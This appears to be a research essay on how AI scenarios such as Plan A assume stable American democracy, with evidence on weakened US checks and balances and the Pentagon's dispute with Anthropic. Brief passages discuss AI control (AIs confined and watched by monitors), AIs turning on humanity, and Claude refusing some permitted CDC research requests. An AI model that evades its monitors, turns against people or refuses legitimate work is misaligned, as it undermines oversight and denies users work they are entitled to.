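Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) lists ten common criticisms of the plan, and "America would never do it" comes first after the claim that superintelligence isn't coming soon. He answers "Not with that attitude" and says anyone who believes the objection should start looking for an alternative. He also quotes Kokotajlo, who thinks it's worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably won't listen. The people behind Plan A give it or something like it only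 a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz names as one of them, argues that partial or clumsier versions would still help, because verification and strong transparency provide most of the benefit.

These replies answer the charge of naivety, since a plan has to be written for a president who might follow it. But a story about a wise president can't show whether constitutional checks could restrain a foolish one, because the courts never have to step in. The assumption is most reasonable for the decision in 2029 and much harder to defend for every president and Congress until 2040.

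Other critics think the plan misjudges the president's power, though they disagree about whether it overestimates or underestimates it. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the United States "is not a unitary executive machine". Congress controls laws and money, courts protect property, agencies overlap, and states influence energy and construction. A formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. On this view, a president couldn't reorganize the industry as quickly as Plan A requires.

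The reader who quoted the campaign passage expects a president to do much more, and asks why the government wouldn't simply take over the AI companies when voters are angry at them and the Defense Production Act is available. The reader argues that a candidate who promised this would appeal to voters more than one who offered a complicated treaty. The reader also doubts that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands, and asks that the scenario at least list its political assumptions.

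The two objections can't both be right about the same country. If Congress, the courts and the states are as strong as Friedman describes, a takeover would face the same obstacles as the deal. A president could take over the labs at will only if those checks had already lost much of their force. Plan A needs a president strong enough to make the labs publish their secrets but restrained enough not to keep the labs for himself. A government can be in that position, but how long it stays there depends on the checks, which the scenario discusses only briefly.

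Plan A also treats the two governments' worst behavior abroad much more carefully than the American government's worst behavior at home. In designing its verification system, Plan A assumes that China will hide as many chips as it can and will suspect the United States of doing the same. It then calculates how long a secret project would take to become dangerous. It could also consider, for example, how many months a White House that obeyed the deal but wanted to stay in power could withhold information from Congress before anyone could prove it.

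### An essay that questions the assumption

Barak does consider that democracy could fail. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he works backward from a disaster and sorts the possible causes into misuse, loss of control over AI, concentration of power, a shift of world power toward authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess" of several problems at once. In one form of concentrated power, "bad actors use AI to turn democratic countries into authoritarian ones".

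Barak's argument about inequality depends on the constitution holding. Some people fear that AI will create a permanent underclass whose labor has no value. Barak replies that this couldn't last "as long as we retain our democratic system of governance", because voters of both parties would demand help. In the next section he acknowledges that many people worry about this assumption. Plan A makes a similar assumption when it says that the electorate solves unemployment with the dividend.

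Barak gives several reasons for concern. Laws that limit government didn't anticipate AI that can identify anonymous people or make serious decisions about millions of them. Congress and the courts have been much slower than the executive to adopt AI, so they may not be able to check a president who uses it to act faster. The few people with access to the most advanced models could also gain large political advantages. He describes the danger as a "country of IRS agents in a datacenter", meaning AI tax officials who would never leak, blow the whistle or resign if told to go after the government's opponents.

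Barak doesn't want AI to be the safeguard. He argues that an AI in a classified system often can't tell whether an order is part of a power grab, because it can't go home, read the news and talk to a neighbor. He also thinks it would be undemocratic for a company to build models that decide when to leak secrets, and writes that if the defense depends on AI heroism, "we have already lost". His position is hard to reconcile with an AI that guards the missiles against a coup, although he praises Plan A for its openness and wide distribution of AI.

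Barak prefers AI that helps people oversee the government. An AI monitor could read many classified documents and then have its memory erased, so officials could safely show it more than they would show a human. The press and ordinary citizens would have powerful AI too. He wants the democratic process to decide how this works, which is sensible while that process functions. But a government that was already avoiding oversight would have little reason to give its overseers better tools, so Congress would probably have to act before it needed the tools.

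Even Barak doesn't describe how an authoritarian turn would happen. He outlines only one sequence of events, for the hot mess scenario, and it runs from job losses and a terrorist attack to war. After the attack, the US government "panics and decides to restrict all new models" from general use. Only labs and national security agencies then have the best AI, and the two sides in the eventual war develop it in secret until one is tempted to strike first. The outline doesn't mention Congress or the courts, although a president with exclusive access to frontier AI could use it at home long before any war.

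### Government projects and a European set of futures

The idea of a government-led project became prominent before most of these scenarios were written. In June 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some form of project to build human-level AI (AGI). He preferred this to leaving superintelligence with a private company, partly because American checks and balances had lasted for more than two centuries.

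*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) starts after such a decision, when the government has already put AGI development into "a single project under its direct control". A footnote suggests that the Defense Production Act might allow this, since the president can use it to make companies accept defense contracts and to control the distribution of materials. The extent of federal control is therefore an explicit premise, but whether the president who runs the project still answers to anyone is a separate question. Depending on the answer, the same safety features could be very reassuring or nearly useless.

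The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, wrote *Advanced AI Possible Futures* for a mainly European audience. Its five scenarios start in 2025 and differ in how fast AI progresses and how concentrated the development of the most advanced systems is. In "The Plateau", "rising geopolitical tensions and economic uncertainty" discourage investors, and AI spreads slowly through offices.

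Neither axis measures the health of American democracy. A scenario in which one American project leads the world would sit at the same point on the chart whether the US president obeyed the courts or ignored them, although the difference would matter a great deal to a European government that depended on American models. CFG's choice is understandable, since two axes are easy to read and its readers can't do much about the US Constitution. But political power can be concentrated even where many labs compete.

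The table applies the fourfold scheme to particular passages.

| Work | Passage or argument | What it takes for granted or explains | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Checks and balances have lasted two centuries | A government project would be accountable | Stated assumption |
| *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* | "a single project under its direct control" | The government has taken charge | Stated assumption |
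| CFG, the two axes | Speed and concentration of development | American institutions aren't a main variable | Unstated default |
| Plan A, American decisions | "wise and foresightful by narrative fiat" | Leaders choose well | Stated assumption |
| Plan A, the 2028 election | "increasingly dramatic ideas on the campaign trail" | An ordinary contested election | Unstated default |
| Plan A, after 2040 | The AI "says no" to a coup | How the constitutional order survives force | Outcome |
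| Barak, on inequality | "as long as we retain our democratic system" | Voters can still make the government act | Stated assumption |
| Barak, on authoritarianism | AI used "to turn democratic countries into authoritarian ones" | How democracy could end | Outcome |
| Barak, the hot mess | The government "panics and decides to restrict" | Nobody reviews the decision | Unstated default |

The other scenarios state their assumptions more often than AI 2027 does, probably because most of them argue for a policy and have to defend it. None of the passages includes a branch that depends on whether the constitution holds. Such a branch would fit most naturally in Plan A, which already has branches for different strategies.

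### Why leave the regime fixed?

One reason is that a story can only follow so many possibilities. Mowshowitz defends Plan A by arguing that a scenario has to choose one path out of many, and that any path will contain unlikely events. Covering every kind of president would make the scenario unreadable. But Plan A's team sketched four alternative strategies in much less detail than the main one, and it says it would welcome scenarios that vary any of its listed assumptions. It could also add a few pages on a president who stops obeying the courts in 2033.

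A more candid reason is lack of expertise. The AI Futures Project writes that it is "much more knowledgeable about AI than the politics of AI", and it has asked people who understand the politics to help. In its account of how it built its scenarios, CFG likewise describes its outside group as having "varied expertise in advanced AI". Forecasters who know little about constitutional law are right to be careful with it. But they had similar gaps in economics and still built what they call a "relatively scrappy model" that others could criticize, and a rough political model would be just as useful.

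The evidence that authors want to avoid partisanship is mostly indirect. Plan A's team left the division of galaxies out of the main text because it worried that Washington policymakers would find it weird, so it considers what such readers will tolerate. Mowshowitz warns that a different framing of the race with China could further politicize the subject. A scenario that predicted the end of American democracy under one party would lose many of that party's readers, and Plan A needs support from both parties to survive several elections.

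Fisher and Barak raise the problem without naming a party, so supporters of either party can imagine a tyrant coming from the other. Fisher advises readers to "assume that one day we'll elect a would-be tyrant" and to design institutions that would survive it. Barak writes that any democracy can slide into authoritarianism, with or without AI.

Many of these authors also think technical risk matters more. Kokotajlo ranks loss of control above concentration of power among the problems superintelligence creates, and thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on humanity under current conditions. If they did, the constitution would hardly matter.

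It matters beforehand, though, because safety in Plan A depends on people who can reject a flawed safety case even when the White House wants it approved. In the 2030s the main protection is control, with AIs confined to guarded data centers, other AIs watching them, and human monitors investigating anything suspicious. If a president can fire the monitors or ignore their reports, the technical safeguards become weaker even though the technology hasn't changed. Plan A relies on regulators for more than a decade, so it needs to explain who protects them.

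## How far have American checks and balances weakened since January 2025?

In 2025 Congress largely stopped checking the president, and the courts and federal watchdogs also weakened. Elections held up much better. On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and President Trump said he would accept the results. Political scientists disagree about whether the United States is still a full democracy.

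### Three ratings of the same country

The scores from V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, fell most steeply. *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), an annual report by the Washington research group Freedom House, shows a much smaller fall. *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), Bright Line Watch's survey of American political scientists, shows a sharp fall followed by a partial recovery.

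| Rating | What it measures | Who does the rating | Before 2025 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, Liberal Democracy Index (0 to 1) | Elections and political freedoms, plus limits on the executive, the rule of law and civil liberties | Country experts, typically five or more per question | 0.75 at the end of 2024 | 0.57 at the end of 2025 |
| Freedom House (0 to 100) | Political rights and civil liberties | Outside analysts, with advisers and staff who review their conclusions | 84 for 2024 | 81 for 2025 |
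| Bright Line Watch (0 to 100) | The overall performance of American democracy | Political scientists, 568 of them in the latest survey listed here | 67 in November 2024 | 60 in July 2026 |

In 2025 the United States had its largest one-year drop on V-Dem's index, which goes back to 1789. Of more than 25,000 yearly scores for all countries, only 36 show a bigger fall. V-Dem puts the 2025 score between 0.51 and 0.62, and even the top of that range is far below the estimate for 2024. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) no longer classes the country as a liberal democracy, meaning one with effective limits on the executive as well as free elections. By the same measure, Viktor Orbán took more than four years to bring about a similar decline in Hungary.

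Freedom House still rates the United States "Free", but the country's score of 81 out of 100 is its lowest since the scale began in 2002, according to eNCA's *US earns its lowest-ever score on freedom index*. Democracy Without Borders notes that the country has lost 12 points over 20 years. It lost nine of those points before Trump's second term.

V-Dem's score fell by 24 percent in a year and Freedom House's by less than 4 percent. V-Dem's score probably fell further because its index gives much more weight to limits on the executive, where most of the damage occurred. Freedom House spreads its points over many rights that Americans still have, such as the right to join a party or practice a religion.

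Bright Line Watch's political scientists gave American democracy their lowest rating, 53, in April 2025. In July 2026 they rated it 60, level with Mexico and well below the United Kingdom, at 83. Bright Line Watch (2026) surveyed 492 political scientists again in October and still described a partial rebound. Several other organizations' evaluations of 2025 also showed a decline, according to *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* (Wike, 2026). In September, International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization, put American democracy at its lowest level in 50 years of measurement, as Schmitz (2026) reported in *State of U.S. democracy reaches new low, report finds*.

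None of these scores accounts for the midterms. V-Dem's experts reassess the quality of elections only in election years, so the 0.57 for 2025 is based partly on the 2024 election.

### Inspectors general and independent agencies

Early in his second term, Trump fired inspectors general at 17 or more agencies, along with the head of the Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblower complaints. Nord and colleagues also cite estimates that more than 300,000 employees left the federal government in 2025, through layoffs or voluntary exits. Their report supplies much of the evidence below on spending, court orders and troops, but it is harshly critical of the administration and covers events only up to early 2026.

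The president's control over independent agencies has since become a matter of constitutional law. In March 2025 Trump fired both Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, without giving cause, the ABA Journal reported. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. A statute let presidents remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court had upheld that limit in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. A district judge relied on that precedent to reinstate her. The Supreme Court then paused the judge's order and took the case, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* recounts.

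On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court voted six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* to overrule the 1935 decision. HR Law Watch's *Supreme Court Affirms Presidential Power to Fire Executive Agency Officials at Will* (2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote that "the President may remove his subordinates at will".

The same day, the Court declined to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* calls that decision narrow because it was based on the administration's failure to let her argue her case. Roberts named the Federal Reserve and the federal courts as bodies that don't necessarily hold executive power. He made no such exception for agencies like the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long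 considered independent* (2026). The FTC can still investigate a frontier lab, but its commissioners now know that the president can fire them for it.

Conservatives defend the ruling as a return to democratic accountability. Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, writes that the Constitution gives "any president" the power to remove people who exercise executive authority. Voters can elect and replace the president but not FTC commissioners, so if the president can't fire the commissioners, it is hard to see how they answer to voters.

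This argument is strong for officials who make and enforce policy. It is much weaker for watchdogs that report on the administration itself, because voters can't hold a president to account for abuses that nobody dares to report. It is also weaker for agencies that help run elections, such as the Election Assistance Commission, which certifies voting systems and distributes election funds. Trump dismissed its last three members in early July 2026, months before the midterms, according to Issue One's *2026 Election Health Check* (2026).

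### Congress and its control of money

V-Dem's measure of how much Congress constrains the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in 2025, the worst result for any part of the index and the lowest level in over a century. V-Dem's experts now think Congress is unlikely to investigate illegal or unethical conduct by the executive.

A 1974 law limits a president's power to withhold money that Congress has approved. Nord and colleagues report that the administration repeatedly canceled or redirected these funds anyway, and that the Supreme Court widened the administration's authority to do so. Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, one of which led to the closure of foreign aid bodies that Congress had created. Congress passed 49 laws, most of them minor. These counts are a crude measure, since a single budget law can matter more than a hundred orders, but they are consistent with a shift of power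 from Congress to the president.

Congress kept most of its formal powers, but its Republican majority chose not to use them. An election can therefore restore much of its check on the president without any new law. AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* reports that Democratic leaders plan to investigate senior officials and how Trump has enriched his family, and that they haven't ruled out impeachment.

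The new majority doesn't take over until January 2027, so in early December 2026 the check was still about as weak as before. Its power will also be limited, because Trump has promised to veto its bills and it is far short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override him. If he withholds money Congress has approved, Congress will probably still need a court to make him spend it.

### Does the administration obey the courts?

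The administration has mostly obeyed the courts, but with serious exceptions. By early 2026 it faced more than 600 lawsuits, and almost 200 cases had reached federal courts of appeals. Nord and colleagues report that the administration refused to follow some court orders, including an early one to unfreeze federal grants, and filed misconduct complaints against judges who had ruled against it. Trump wrote that "He who saves his country does not violate any law."

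When the Supreme Court ruled against his tariffs in February 2026, Trump insulted the justices and imposed a new 10 percent global tariff under a different law. Nord and colleagues treat the new tariff as a way around the Court. That seems a little harsh, because he looked for another legal basis instead of ignoring the ruling, which would have been far more serious. But it shows how little a defeat in court may constrain a president who has other statutes to try.

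The courts have also protected some of his opponents. Trump issued orders against law firms that had represented his political enemies, and four federal judges ruled that the orders violated the firms' constitutional rights. The Justice Department appealed. V-Dem's score for judicial limits on the executive fell from 0.90 to 0.84, its lowest level since 1900, but the score for Congress fell much more.

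A win in court can also come too late. Slaughter won before a district judge and an appeals court but never got her independence back.

### Troops in American cities

In 2025 Trump sent National Guard and Marine units into several cities, most of them governed by Democrats. Nord and colleagues say the troops deterred demonstrations, though about 7 million people joined the "No Kings" protests that October. In December 2025 the Supreme Court left in place an order blocking a National Guard deployment in Illinois (*Trump v. Illinois*).

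The government then shifted its focus to Minnesota and to civilian agents, sending up to 2,000 additional Homeland Security personnel to the state in January 2026, according to Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026). The operation in Minneapolis and St. Paul led to more than 4,000 arrests, and immigration officers shot and killed two people.

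These events look more like intimidation than an attempted self-coup, because nobody sent troops to stop a legislature from voting, as Yoon did in Seoul. But the use of immigration officers shows that soldiers' duty to refuse unlawful orders offers no protection when a president can send a large armed force that isn't part of the military.

### The midterm elections of 2026

The administration tried several ways to change the conditions of the vote. Texas Republicans redrew the state's congressional districts outside the usual ten-year cycle, California Democrats responded with a new map, and other states followed. The White House tried to centralize voter lists and restrict voting by mail. OPB's *How Democrats in Congress are preparing for Trump midterm election interference* (2026) reports that in a televised address in July, Trump urged Congress to require proof of citizenship for voter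 registration and said anyone who opposed this wanted to cheat. Just Security's *The Trump Administration’s Strategy for Reshaping Elections* (2026) compares these measures to Orbán's.

Republicans lost both chambers of Congress in the 2026 midterms despite new maps in Texas and Florida. Democrats flipped at least seven Senate seats and held 54 to the Republicans' 44 on the morning after the vote, with Alaska and Mississippi undecided, according to The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026). They had also passed the 218 seats needed to control the House. Republicans had hoped the new maps would bring them as many as nine seats, but Democrats won some of the targeted districts. Trump told an interviewer that he was "absolutely willing to accept those results", according to International Business Times' *Democrats Flip House and Senate in 2026 Midterms* (2026).

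In Langfitt's NPR story *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms* (2026), Steven Levitsky credits the lawyers who challenged the administration's measures and the courts that often blocked them. A White House spokeswoman told Langfitt that the story was ridiculous and that Trump had "done more than any other president to ensure we have free and fair elections".

The midterms are the best evidence that American checks still work, but they were a fairly easy test. Brendan Nyhan, a co-director of Bright Line Watch, thinks the result was too clear to deny. Nobody knows what would have happened if control of the Senate had depended on a few thousand votes in one state. Alaska offered a hint. The administration sued there to block certification if the Republican senator, Dan Sullivan, lost, because a second Dan Sullivan was on the ballot. The presidency wasn't at stake either, and a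 president has much more to lose when it is.

The voters' motives are another reason for caution. Nyhan attributes the result mainly to the economy and the war in Iran, and much less to Trump's treatment of democratic institutions. A president who weakened the same checks while prices were stable might have kept his majority.

### Is the United States still a full democracy?

Levitsky, Lucan Way and Daniel Ziblatt argue that the country became a competitive authoritarian regime in 2025 but can still reverse course. The Democratic victory makes that label harder to defend, because Levitsky himself says the attempts to tilt this election failed. It doesn't refute the label, since Hungary's opposition also won under such a regime. The main evidence for it is now how the government has treated the press, law firms and its critics between elections.

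Political scientists were divided even before the vote. In July, 55 percent of those Bright Line Watch surveyed said the country had free and fair elections with moderate checks on power, 41 percent said it had unfair elections with weak checks, and only 3 percent said it had fair elections with strong checks. The survey had no option for fair elections with weak checks, which is close to what V-Dem's scores indicate, so some of the apparent disagreement may come from the available answers.

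Critics also question whether political scientists can judge Trump fairly. *Experts Say Democracy Is Eroding, but Their Bias Is Showing*, published by the conservative outlet Liberty Nation, accuses Bright Line Watch of leaning left. The worry is reasonable. V-Dem uses several raters so that no single opinion dominates, but this doesn't help if most of them share the same politics. Experts have also been too pessimistic before. Bright Line Watch adjusts their forecasts to correct for this, and this autumn experts widely expected prominent Republicans to deny the legitimacy of the midterm results, which didn't happen.

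Bias probably can't explain the whole decline. The same survey's ratings rose by seven points between April 2025 and July 2026, while Trump was in office, which is odd if respondents were only expressing dislike of him. The most important evidence also doesn't depend on ratings. Trump fired the inspectors general and the commissioners, and the Supreme Court gave him the power to fire more. He also lost major court cases and then an election, whose result he accepted.

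### Direction, level and reversibility

American checks and balances weakened sharply in 2025, and the record since then has been mixed. Expert ratings recovered somewhat, and voters replaced a Congress that had deferred to the president. But in the same year, the *Slaughter* ruling removed a protection that independent agencies had relied on for nine decades.

It is harder to agree on how democratic the United States now is, but the disagreement is narrower than the labels suggest. Elections are fair enough for the ruling party to lose badly, while the limits on a president between elections are much weaker than in 2024. Nord and colleagues, among the harshest judges, don't count the United States as an autocracy, though they do count the other four of the world's five most populous countries as autocracies.

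Some of these checks would be easier to restore than others. Congress can start holding hearings again in January, and a later president could appoint independent inspectors general, though replacing the experienced staff who left would take longer. An election can't undo the ruling on removal power, because Congress can't restore the commissioners' protection by statute. Only a later Supreme Court ruling or a constitutional amendment could restore it, and until then presidents of either party will have the same power.

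Poland's experience suggests that recovery can be slow even when the government wants it. In 2023, voters there removed the party responsible for the country's democratic backsliding, but at the end of 2025 Poland's democracy score was still below its 2015 level. The political scientists Bright Line Watch surveyed in July expected American democracy to be rated 72 in 2032 if a Democrat wins the 2028 presidential election, 67 if a Republican without Trump's endorsement wins, and 49 if a Republican he has endorsed wins.

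## What has the executive branch done to control frontier labs?

As of late November 2026, the executive branch had not taken over any frontier lab, but it had tried to cut Anthropic off from the government and from every company that does business with the military. It did this because Anthropic wouldn't drop two limits on how the military could use its AI. Courts blocked part of this and upheld part. The administration had mostly asked the labs to police the safety of their own work.

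### What a president can already do

A president who wants to pressure a lab can use several laws that Congress has passed over the decades, mostly with foreign enemies or wartime factories in mind.

Contracts are the simplest tool. The government decides whose AI it buys and on what terms. Congress can attach conditions to the money, and a company that thinks an agency broke the procurement rules can complain to Congress's auditors or sue. The Constitution also limits officials' use of contracts to punish a company for what it says.

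A supply-chain designation goes further, because other contractors may have to drop the company too. Two laws allow it. A 2010 law lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems if an "adversary" might use its products for sabotage or spying. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the safeguards: the secretary must consult procurement officials, determine in writing that no less intrusive measure would work, and notify committees in Congress. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that a 2018 law covers executive agencies in general and refers to "any person" instead of an adversary. Companies challenge a designation under the 2018 law directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

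Export controls let the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends advanced chips or other sensitive technology abroad. Congress exempted these decisions from most of the court review that agency decisions usually receive, so a lab that was refused a license would have to challenge the refusal mainly on constitutional grounds.

Once a president declares an emergency over a foreign threat, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets him block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. He couldn't easily use this against a lab's domestic business, but he could cut off its foreign investors and customers. Courts can review how he uses the act, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs Trump had imposed under it. Congress can vote to end the emergency, but the president can veto that.

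Under the Defense Production Act, the president can require companies to fill defense contracts before other orders and can allocate scarce materials and facilities. Congress has to renew the act periodically, and a company can sue over an order. It is unclear whether the president could use the act to force a lab to supply a model without the limits the lab has always imposed. In 1952, the Supreme Court ended President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills because he had gone beyond what the law allowed.

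### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

The Pentagon and Anthropic had a good relationship until early 2026. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms for the military banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

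In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. These threats contradict each other, since a company's products can't be both too dangerous to use and essential to national defense.

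Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, before the deadline had passed, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even if it had nothing to do with defense. Both men did this in social media posts. The Pentagon's written justification, a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, is dated March 2.

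Agencies obeyed within days. On February 28, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use Claude. The Securities and Exchange Commission told staff to remove Claude. Congress designed both agencies to be fairly independent of the White House, and they obeyed four months before the Supreme Court let presidents fire the commissioners of such agencies at will.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, under both the 2010 and the 2018 law, while negotiations continued in private. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on the latest contract draft, but the two sides never reached a deal. The Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

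### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and Washington on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's boycott and the designation under the 2010 law. In August she ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused the 2010 law.

Much of Lin's evidence came from the government. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael wrote in a memo that the risk grew when the company became more hostile in the press. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Anthropic can't change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and can't see what the Pentagon asks the model to do. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

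The D.C. Circuit took the opposite view of the designation under the 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, reasoning that having judges manage military technology in wartime was a greater concern than one company's financial loss. On September 25 it upheld the designation, two to one. The judges in the majority, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, are both Trump appointees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

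The majority held that the 2018 law doesn't require hostile intent, so it was enough that Claude might not work when the military needed it. It treated the Pentagon's failure to give Anthropic the required notice as a harmless mistake. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

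The two rulings are compatible on the wording of the laws, since "any person" is broader than "adversary", but their factual findings are much harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. The D.C. Circuit found that the designation came from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term, not from the criticism.

Anthropic's loss matters more to its customers than its win because, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out, the government only had to win once. Trump had likewise turned to a second law after he lost the tariff case. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the 2018 law against other American companies whose restrictions get in its way. Most frontier labs have some such restrictions.

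On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed rehearing on November 18, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). On November 20 the request was still pending and the designation still in force.

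The punishment has not ruined Anthropic. The company had feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, but it went public on November 19 at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Michael told CNBC the next day that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. Lin's early injunction and the company's wealth presumably helped. A smaller lab that relied on the Pentagon for most of its income might have given in before the deadline.

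### Should a supplier set limits on the military?

The government mainly argues that a company shouldn't have a veto over lawful military operations, because voters elect the commander in chief. Hegseth wrote that the commander in chief and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". The President in *AI 2027* reasons in much the same way about OpenBrain's CEO. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the Pentagon also said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. On this view, the dispute was about who decides what the military may do.

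There is also a practical argument that soldiers should not have to wait for a software company's permission. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Claude had also refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who were using the commercial version, although Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty such limits create in military operations.

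Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions. It said that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human control, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing surveillance law didn't anticipate what AI can now do. For example, officials could use AI to combine scattered records about millions of people in ways that no law forbids because they weren't possible before. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

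That offer is the strongest part of the company's case. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude whenever it liked, so Anthropic couldn't veto a military operation. It could only refuse to sell its product for two purposes. The government's argument therefore justifies ending the contract, but does much less to justify telling every defense contractor to stop dealing with the company.

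Michael has since described much broader limits, telling CNBC that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. The court record mentions only two remaining restrictions. Either he meant other terms, or the two sides disagree about what those two restrictions cover.

Both uses matter for democratic backsliding because they replace soldiers and analysts who could refuse orders. The scope of "all lawful uses" can also change with the rules. If the Defense Department withdrew its directive on autonomous weapons, the clause would allow more than it did when the company signed.

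Anthropic's limits were a weak safeguard, though, because they depended on the Pentagon keeping its word. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Limits trained into a model would be harder to ignore, but the D.C. Circuit counted the way Anthropic trains Claude as part of the risk. The court's reasoning could also apply to a model that refuses orders it considers unlawful, which Davidson and colleagues recommend as a protection against coups.

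### A voluntary accord and a presidential task force

For most of this period, the Trump administration avoided regulating the labs. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI, which had used the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety tests to the government. In June 2026 he partly changed course and set up a voluntary government review of the most capable models before release, as PPC Land reported. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the review, according to Fortune (2026).

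In mid-September Trump rejected calls for guardrails on AI, saying the only one needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*). Taken literally, this position makes AI safety depend on who wins each future presidential election, since the winner in 2028 will have the same legal tools.

On September 29 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives who lead or help lead Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. In an order the same day, Trump told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so a government policy on "super intelligence" may concern any AI, not only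 AI that is better than the best humans at everything.

The Accord is one page long. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all this. The monitoring covers dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and whether models break into other systems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government doesn't appoint a common auditor and that the text doesn't prescribe a testing method. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

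These promises could still do some good, since an auditor might find a secret loyalty and a board committee might stop a reckless CEO, at least where the CEO doesn't control the board. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes. But none of the promises lets anyone check what the government does with a lab's models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The text of the promises does say it may later make sense to turn the steps into law.

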